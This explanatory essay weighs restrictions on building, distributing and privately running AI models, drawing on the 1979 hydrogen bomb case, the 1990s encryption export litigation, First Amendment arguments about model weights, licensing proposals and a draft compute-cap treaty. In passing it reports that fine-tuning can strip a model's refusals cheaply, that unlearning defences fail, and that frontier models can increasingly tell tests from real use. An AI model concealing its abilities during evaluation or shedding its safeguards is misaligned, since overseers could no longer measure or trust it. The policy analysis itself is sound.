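# Restricting who may build, publish and privately use AI models: does it keep AI capabilities secret and unaccountable?

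## What is being restricted, and the two sides of the argument

Governments and AI companies restrict who may build, distribute and privately run AI models. A government may require a licence or ban an export, and a company may keep a model on its own servers or offer it only to customers it has approved. Both usually cite safety, because a model that helps an engineer find flaws in software can also help an attacker find them. Critics answer that under these limits only a few companies and officials know what the most capable models can do, and nobody outside can check them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes the dispute as being about who may build, copy and distribute AI, and who decides when doing so threatens security.

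### How a model comes to exist, and what a download gives

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and can also train it to refuse dangerous requests. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

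At the end of training, the developer has a set of files full of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer to a request. Running it takes far less computing power than training did, though the largest models still need expensive hardware and people who know how to use it.

Most people use a model through a product that its developer has built around it, and never handle the model's files. The product has a chat window, perhaps a web search, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the refusals the model was trained to make, because those are stored in the weights, but not the filters, which are part of the product.

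Developers release models to different degrees. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Other developers let people use a model through an app, or through an API, an interface that lets programmers send the model requests and sometimes train it further. All of these are closed models, because the weights stay with the developer. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

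Every request to an online AI service passes through the developer's machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these controls works on a downloaded copy. Its holder can run the model offline on confidential data, study its internal workings, pass it on, and keep an old version after the developer has found a serious fault in it.

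Someone who holds a copy of a model can also change it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but it can also remove the model's refusals. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, put the price of removing such guardrails at under $200. OpenAI offers fine-tuning too, but through its API, where it forbids some kinds of training material and requires customers to upload their data to its servers.

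### Building, distributing, private use

Building a model can mean training one from scratch, as a start-up might do on rented chips, or, on a much smaller scale, training an existing model further, as a hospital might do with its own X-ray images. A rule against building might require a licence above a certain size, or work indirectly by keeping advanced chips out of a country. Developers can also build by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers can therefore use another company's online service to build their own model, which is why companies try to control what customers do with the outputs.

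Distributing a model means giving its weights to others. Typically, a programmer uploads the model to Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, so that strangers can download it. A government could forbid the upload or order the site to take the files down. People disagree about how much this would achieve. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argued that a US ban would be effective because people get weights from hosting sites and run them on cloud companies' servers, and US law can reach all of these companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It says that removing models from the big sites stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody else has kept.

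Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives an example of private use in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident in Iran, India or Thailand is planning a protest overnight and needs an AI assistant. If she types her plans into a commercial chatbot, the company can read them, and her government can ask the company for them. If she instead runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, her plans stay there. Gladstein concedes that this is at an early stage, since models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants that activists need. A rule against private use would forbid her to have or run the model, and the authorities would need some way of knowing what is on her laptop to enforce it.

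Building, publishing and privately using an AI model are legally separate acts, but restricting one often limits the others in practice. If distributing a frontier model is banned, using one privately remains legal, but most people can't do it because almost nobody can afford to build their own.

### What exactly is secret

At least three things about an AI model can be secret: its weights, what it can do, and the reasons for restricting it. People on both sides speak of "secret" or "closed" AI without distinguishing between them.

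Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model without seeing its weights. In October 2026 the top eight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. Ranking them only required sending questions and scoring the answers. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this kind of testing establishes only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. To get nearer the upper bound, a tester has to tamper with the model, for example by fine-tuning it for a dangerous task, which requires access to the weights or something close to it.

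Publishing a model's weights does not fully reveal why it behaves as it does or what it can do, either. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from Nigerian formal English in the training data, but outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess. Dangerous abilities are harder to study because they may appear only after skilled fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues add that frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

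Strict capability secrecy, meaning that outsiders cannot find out what a model can do, is most plausible for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders cannot query them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the public and policymakers know least about these systems, but acknowledges that companies sometimes have trade secrets to protect.

The reasons for a restriction can be public while the model's weights and detailed test results are not. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 and said openly that it did so because the model could be used for both attack and defence. It let vetted security partners test the model first, widened access in stages, and then published the full weights. During that time, only a chosen few had the detailed test results. (This is the developer's own account, since Z.ai co-wrote the framework by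 Tse and colleagues that describes these events.) The reasons could also be secret while the model is public, for example if an official forbade companies to use a model that anyone can download and test, and classified the assessment behind the order.

### The critics' argument

The case against restriction runs from access to knowledge and from knowledge to power:

1. A restriction lowers the number of people who may hold a model or examine it.
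2. With fewer people examining the model, fewer know what it can do. *This step needs evidence.*
3. People who do not know what a model can do cannot check the claims and decisions of those who do.
4. The few who have both the models and the knowledge gain power over everyone else, and may abuse it.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced systems.

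The argument is weakest where it assumes that people must hold a model to know its abilities. Millions of people use closed models every day and discover things about them that the developer did not announce. A developer can give auditors full access without publishing the model, and a law can require it to disclose its test results. But Nobel and colleagues note that outside experts cannot independently verify a closed model's safety and must trust the company's word. Showing that restrictions hid a capability in a given case would require evidence that outsiders learned of it late, or misjudged it, because they lacked access. Any claim that power was abused needs separate evidence, because being able to abuse it does not prove that anyone did.

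Publishing weights may spread power less than critics of restriction hope. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded any company with more than 700 million monthly users, and Meta did not release the training data. Outsiders could adjust the model, but they still depended on Meta to build the next one.

### The defenders' argument

The case for restriction starts from harm:

1. Some capabilities enable grave harm, such as a large cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon.
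2. Once a developer has released the weights of a model with such capabilities, it can neither recall them nor monitor their use, and others can strip out the safeguards.
3. Attackers may gain more from the model than defenders do. *This step needs evidence.*
4. Somebody must therefore limit access to some models, at least until tests have shown what they can do.

Both sides agree that released weights cannot be recalled. They mostly agree that others can remove the safeguards, though how easily depends on the method. Leading techniques try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers defeated them by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data works much better, although a user can still supply the missing information when running the model. Not every misuser needs technical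 skill, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for everyone else.

Whether attackers gain more than defenders is much less certain. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even if all went well. He presented this as a question for testing to settle, and rejected a ban on open-weight models as a category. In computer security, defenders could gain more, because they can run an open-weight model on their own systems, adapt it, and respond to an attack without waiting for a supplier. Tse and colleagues expect open release to lower the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and spread to attackers.

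Both arguments can be right, because a restriction can prevent an attack and also leave a company unaccountable. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by a supporter of open weights, describes the disagreement as one over when a risk justifies holding a model back, and whether doing so improves safety or mainly concentrates power in the largest laboratories. People on both sides fear concentrated power. Amodei's statement suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and secret police.

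Much of the practical debate is about arrangements between full openness and full secrecy, in which the weights stay closed to the public but selected outsiders can examine the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues think that access for vetted researchers and auditors keeps many of the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny. A critic will ask who does the vetting, because examiners whom the developer picks and can drop may learn what the model can do and still be unable to hold anybody to account.

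Companies on every side of the argument have a financial interest in it, which makes their testimony harder to weigh. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia makes AI chips and has acquired Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of open models.

### Five questions to ask of a restriction

Arguments this general cannot show whether a particular restriction was wise. The answers to five questions can at least show what it did.

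1. *Which act does it restrict: building, distributing or private use?* A rule that its authors describe as a limit on distribution may in practice decide who can use a model at all.
2. *Who keeps access?* The answer may be the developer's own staff, paying customers, chosen partners, a government agency, or people who downloaded a copy before the rule took effect.
3. *Who can learn what the model is able to do?* Holding the weights, sending requests to a service and reading a company's test report give very different amounts of knowledge.
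4. *Who must give reasons, and to whom?* A press release gives reasons to everyone and answers to no one. Accountability requires somebody who can check the reasons and change the decision, such as a court, a regulator or a legislature.
5. *What misuse does it prevent?* The comparison has to be with what people could already do by other means, a difference known as marginal risk. It also has a time limit. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor*, so a restriction on a single model may buy a delay and little else.

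## Earlier attempts to stop publication: the hydrogen bomb article and encryption code

People on both sides of the AI dispute draw on two earlier attempts by the US government to stop the publication of technical knowledge. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to ban a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. In the 1990s it required a licence from anyone who wanted to put encryption software on the internet. (Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.)

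### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* asked the US Department of Energy to check the technical details of a draft article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public, but the department disagreed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "restricted data" unless the government has declassified them. Such information is therefore secret from its creation, even when a journalist works it out without seeing any government files. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages, but the magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

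On 26 March 1979, federal judge Warren ordered the magazine not to publish those passages (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance. US courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishment after publication. When a government prosecutes a writer for a published text, the public can read the text and judge whether the prosecution is fair, but if the government bans it beforehand, people outside the courtroom have to trust that it is dangerous. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, so a government that wants a prior restraint must overcome a heavy presumption against it. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop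 ships in wartime.

Warren decided that the article was one of these exceptions. He found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think the article would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. The magazine's side objected that other countries would eventually build the bomb anyway. He answered that a delay can matter a great deal, and that only five countries had the bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

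The judge based his decision on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the mistake could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Defenders of AI restrictions reason similarly when they point out that released weights cannot be recalled. The problem is that this reasoning compares how bad the two mistakes would be but takes little account of how likely they are, so a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any ban.

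The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, argued, as critics of AI restrictions still do, that the country's security depended on informed public debate and that the government's system of secrecy was oppressive and did not work. Warren replied that people can debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb.

The government at least had to give its reasons to a judge, and the magazine could dispute them with its own experts. The judge considered appointing independent experts but decided they would only add to the conflicting opinions, so he had to choose between the two sides' witnesses. One of the government's witnesses, the physicist Hans Bethe, stated that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew the design.

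The ban lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers published the secret information and the government gave up. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the Seventh Circuit appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, and the article came out in November. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so the opinion that supporters of restriction can cite is that of a single trial judge.

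### Encryption under the arms export rules

In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials argued that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers from American intelligence agencies. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

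Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies spread over the internet from 1991, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether he had broken the export rules. They closed it in 1996 without charging him. By then people in many countries were using PGP.

Daniel Bernstein ran into the same rules as a graduate student at Berkeley. He noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any data into a short string of characters from which nobody can work out the original. He thought the distinction absurd and, to prove it, wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that turned a hash function into an encryption method. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, a description of it in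 English or his academic paper about it. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules. Officials judged each application for an export licence by whether the export fitted US security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, unless they referred the matter to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court. The rules also let people print encryption code in a book but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

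### What the courts held about source code

Bernstein won in the trial court and then, in May 1999, in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Writing for two of the three judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

Fletcher first had to decide whether a computer program can be speech. Programmers write source code, text in a programming language that trained people can read. A computer cannot use it directly, so another program translates it into object code, the instructions that the machine follows. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that source code is different because it can also make a computer do something. She replied that if this were enough to remove protection,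 the government could license speech itself once computers obeyed spoken commands. She limited her ruling, writing that much software expresses nothing, and gave no opinion on object code.

She also objected to the procedure. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, a licensing scheme for speech must decide within a short, fixed time and allow prompt court review. The government must also be the one to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed each of these tests.

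Fletcher also explained that courts worry so much about licences for speech because people may censor themselves to please the official who grants the licence, and because the official can hide abuses of the power. Software sellers subject to the encryption rules had told the National Research Council, which advises the US government, that they kept their complaints about the licensing process to themselves because they depended on the regulators. This is some of the best evidence in either episode for the critics' view that restrictions make power harder to check, since it suggests that licensing can silence the companies that know most about how officials are using it.

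The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought the majority had misunderstood what most people do with encryption code. In his view, a few academics read it, but nearly everyone else wants to run it. He compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought the government could regulate the export of such a tool.

Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The trial court ruled against him because it considered such code inherently functional. In 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, disagreed. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate (Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may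 regulate what the code does if the regulation passes a test called intermediate scrutiny. This test requires a rule to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and to restrict speech no more than necessary. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

### How the rules were relaxed

Bernstein's victory did not last. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). Before the rehearing could take place, the government loosened its controls on open-source encryption software. The court sent the case back to the trial judge in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

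Bernstein thought the new rules were still too strict. A 2002 statement from his side, preserved in the Politech mailing list archive, said that cryptographers had to send their software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners, and also had to wait for approval if the source code was not publicly available. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the rules. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that the lawyer told the judge officials did not want an email from researchers at a conference every time they changed an algorithm. The judge dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, because Bernstein could no longer show that they threatened him.

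The slogan "code is speech" therefore has less legal support than its users often suppose. The best-known opinion in its favour is not binding, and the government relaxed its rules before any appeals court could issue a final ruling on them. Researchers gained a lot of freedom in practice, but part of it depended on a promise not to enforce the law, which is easier to withdraw than a court decision.

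### How well the comparison fits AI weights

Like encryption code, model weights can be copied by anyone at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. PGP spread abroad while prosecutors were still investigating its author, and the hydrogen bomb design was published while an injunction was in force. A government that wants to stop the spread of a model's weights has to act before they are released.

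However, a copy of a model may be more useful than the bomb article was. A country that read Morland's article still needed factories, nuclear material and years of work, while someone who downloads a model has a finished product and needs only the computers to run it. If the model really can help people build a weapon, Warren's worry about speeding them up applies more strongly to it. But people often disagree about what a new AI model can do, whereas everyone in Warren's courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb does.

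This also makes his answer to Knoll less convincing when applied to AI. Citizens could know the bomb was dangerous without seeing its design, but outside researchers may need a model's weights to find out how dangerous it is. This is because the most revealing tests involve altering the model, as Tse and colleagues argue.

Encryption mainly protects the person using it. A criminal could use PGP to hide messages but not to break into somebody else's computer, whereas a capable model might help with the break-in. Fletcher saw public access to encryption as a way for everyone to recover some of the privacy lost to electronic communication. Gladstein's dissident, who runs a model on her own laptop, has a similar claim. That claim is strong if the model can organise a protest, but weaker if someone could also use it to attack a power station.

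A programmer can follow Bernstein's idea by reading Snuffle's source code, but nobody can understand a model's weights just by looking at them. In this respect weights are closer to object code, on which Fletcher gave no opinion.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Legal scholars disagree about whether publishing model weights is protected speech. In mid-2024 Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them and no human can read them. On this view, a law that limits their release because of what they can do regulates a tool. They accept that some AI laws would still be unconstitutional, such as a ban on models that criticise the government. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing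 weights is conduct, because people do not use them to communicate with each other.

The lawyer Paradis (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a language model's weights are an encoded form of its training text, and that people exercise editorial judgment when they choose that text. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on transcripts from the rival channel MSNBC. He compares the weights to the pits on a CD, which nobody can read but which encode music that the law protects. The comparison is imperfect, since a CD player reproduces a song that somebody recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis concedes that a model transforms its material far more than a CD does, but sees no reason in existing law why that should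 matter. His argument covers only language models, and he assumes that a model of protein folding, which may matter more for biological weapons, gets no more protection than other scientific data.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, fought the encryption rules in the 1990s. In June 2026, after the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, it argued in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that limits on access to models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption, and that officials can easily abuse export controls. It also accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify some limited regulation.

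The most recent appeals court ruling on code makes the argument for protection harder, though it did not concern AI. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns, and Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. In February 2026 Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Courts must consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. Under this approach, a researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them might have a better claim than a company that publishes them so that customers can run a chatbot. Defense Distributed has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on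 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

Even if the courts decide that weights are speech, the government could still restrict them. Paradis wants judges to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, but he notes that laws protecting national security have sometimes met that test. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that software for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it upheld a ban on distributing the software under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy.

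In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Under the standards Fletcher applied to encryption, officials would have to decide each application by a fixed deadline, even if it was referred to the President. To stop a release, officials would have to go to court promptly and prove that it was dangerous.

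## Proposals to license or forbid the building of powerful models

The encryption rules governed what programmers could publish. Since 2023 some researchers have proposed intervening earlier, by requiring a licence to train the most capable AI models or by banning their training. Such a rule could stop a dangerous model from being built, so there would be no weights to keep from spreading. But someone would have to decide who may build these models and check that nobody else does.

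### A licence to build

In July 2023, 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes set out a plan for such licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They were concerned with general-purpose models that might have abilities that could threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use had such abilities, but thought the next generation might.

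They argued that rules for hospitals, banks and other users of AI would not be enough, for three reasons. The first is that developers may not know what they have built, which they call the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but a particular skill, such as answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly (some researchers dispute this). Users also discover abilities after release, as when they found that a model solves problems better if asked to reason step by step.

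The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model. Users keep finding ways around its refusals, and people can use the same skill for advertising or propaganda. The proliferation problem is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A thief can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

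Under the plan, experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards. Developers would register their most advanced projects and report on them to a regulator, and the law would protect employees who revealed dangers. To get developers to follow the standards, governments could start with voluntary certification, then give an authority the power to investigate and fine companies, and finally require licences.

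A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a new medicine. A bill before Congress revived this idea in 2026. A developer would need a licence to develop a model before training began, and might have to show that it could protect the weights from theft. The authors compared this second kind of licence with US permits for experimental aircraft and the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous germs. They thought a licence for release alone might come too late, because a company may use a model internally, or lose it to thieves, before releasing it. They wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

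The suggested standards rely heavily on testing. A developer would test each model for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably does what people intend. Outside experts would also test it, with enough time, money and access to do it properly, and would publish their results or send them to a regulator. If the tests found no severe risk, the developer could release the model without special limits. If the tests found both dangerous and safe uses, the developer might have to check its customers' identities and restrict fine-tuning. If severe risks remained, the developer should withhold the model and consider deleting it.

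### Howard's case against controlling development

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI models, read the paper before publication and answered it the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that controls on development would probably fail, and would be most dangerous if AI became as powerful as supporters of the controls feared. He had made a related point in May in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which held that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

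Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will use it only for good. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model away from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Meanwhile, staff at the company that built it have the full model and can use it to help build the next one. They also know more about it than the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

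If AI does become enormously powerful, Howard continues, everyone who wants money or power will try to get a full model. Training one cost about $100 million in 2023, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Others could steal the weights, blackmail an employee, or work their way into a senior job at a licensed company or in the government department that makes the decisions. Rich or ruthless people would then have the strongest models, and everyone else would have the restricted service. Howard thinks the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

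He also argued that governments could not enforce such controls without mass surveillance. Watching the big data centres would not be enough, because the graphics chips in gaming computers can also train models. In 2023 gamers had more computing capacity than the whole AI field, and volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they had already done for scientific projects. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor personal computers. Howard quoted Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and had said elsewhere that such policing "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

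Howard would regulate the use of AI instead. People who caused harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass a safety check first. If DNA printers could make a dangerous germ, he would secure the printers, which he considered a much smaller job than controlling the world's computers.

Howard is persuasive about unequal access, but less so when he claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The developer's staff, or anyone who steals the model, can use it as soon as it is trained. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, so it does little to deter an attacker who does not expect to be caught or to survive.

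### Exemptions and outside auditors

A licensing scheme need not cover small developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model whose training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, which is probably more than any developer had used by mid-2023. A student or a hospital that built a modest model would not have to deal with the regulator. They also wanted governments to help smaller companies with the cost of complying.

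The computation threshold protects people who build small models, but Howard's complaint was about who gets the strongest ones. An open-source group that wanted to match the leading companies would still need a licence, and probably could not get one, because it could not promise that nobody would alter its model after downloading it. Publishing models below the threshold might also be restricted. Somebody could download a model just under the threshold and train it further until it crossed it, so the authors considered some requirements for publishing models that had used a tenth or a hundredth as much computation.

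The other reply to Howard is that independent people could oversee the licensed companies. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could concentrate power in these companies, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse it, and that industry could capture the regulator. To counter capture, they proposed that the regulator draw on independent experts, rotate its staff and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

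Outside testers and protected whistleblowers could tell the public more about frontier models than it learns when companies regulate themselves, so licensing might reduce secrecy in that respect. But if the testers reported only to the regulator, everyone else would have to trust the regulator. The authors also proposed government support for wide access to low-risk systems, to spread the benefits of AI, but those are not the systems that worried Howard.

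Some of the authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would probably have been among the first companies to receive licences. This is a good reason to want a regulator that does not depend on such companies for its expertise, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### A treaty against larger models

Some people consider licensing far too weak, because no regulator knows how to tell whether a vastly more capable model is safe. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that would stop development instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to prevent AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task until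 people know how to make it safe, which may take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They therefore limit the amount of computation. Their limits are far lower than the exemption of 2023:

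| Operations used in training | Anderljung and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Exempt | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Exempt | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Exempt, with possible duties on publishing the weights | Banned |
| Above 10²⁶ | Licence to release, perhaps also to build | Banned |

The treaty's ban begins at a hundredth of the computation that the licensing plan would have exempted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its training would have been illegal under the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

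To train a model in the middle range, a developer would have to hand over all the training code, give inspectors access to the data, and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve in writing. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Its technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

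Under these rules, no company could secretly and legally build a much stronger model, so insiders would have fewer new capabilities to hide. But companies that had trained models above the limit before the treaty could still sell access to them, while a newcomer would need a special exception to train a rival. The companies leading when the treaty began would therefore keep their lead for as long as it lasted.

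Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign. Their paper describes a gradual route, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information between the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, recommends against smaller first steps.

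The draft also rests on a judgement that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. If they could, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and the drafters expected controls on running models to be more invasive. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed today might need controls on running them too.

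### A home computer and a university cluster

The treaty covers any cluster of connected chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centres. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Governments would have to make sure that every such cluster was in a declared facility open to inspection.

Suppose a hobbyist trains small models on a gaming computer. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so she would have to connect roughly 50 to 160 such computers to exceed the hardware limit. She would need approval once her training reached 10²² operations. That would take 117 days of continuous running on a single H100, and between one and three years on her own computer. The hardware rules would therefore not apply to her, and she could hardly exceed the training limits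 by accident.

Now suppose a university department owns servers with eight H100s each. With two servers it has exactly 16 chips and need not declare them. With a third it has 24, and the draft gives three such servers in one building as an example of a cluster that the treaty covers. Moving the third server across the campus would not help if the machines still worked together or had a fast enough connection. The times below use the drafters' assumptions about how efficiently the chips work:

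| Equipment | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Covered cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | 1 to 3 years | About 100 to 320 years | No |
| One H100 | 117 days | 32 years | No |
| Two servers (16 H100s) | 7.3 days | 2 years | No |
| Three servers (24 H100s) | 4.9 days | 16 months | Yes |

With three servers, the department would have to report its cluster and probably move it to a larger, monitored data centre. It would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. It could train a model for four days without approval. A three-week run would take about 4 × 10²² operations and would need approval from both inspectors.

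A private person could therefore own up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, run existing models on them and train small ones in private. It is less clear how she would buy them. The draft would have officials track sales of AI chips, approve transfers in advance, and follow every new chip until it is in a declared cluster. Because the draft counts graphics processors as AI chips, these articles, read literally, could cover a gamer's new graphics card. However, the commentary on them describes only "reasonable" efforts to monitor larger sales and rejects a register of every loose chip. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to a later annex, and that definition would make a great difference to ordinary buyers.

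### Limits on research and publication

The treaty restricts research so that governments do not have to monitor home computers, which Howard had predicted effective controls would require. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the university's two undeclared servers could train it in about a week. Eventually a home computer would be enough. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor all home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to stop training methods from improving.

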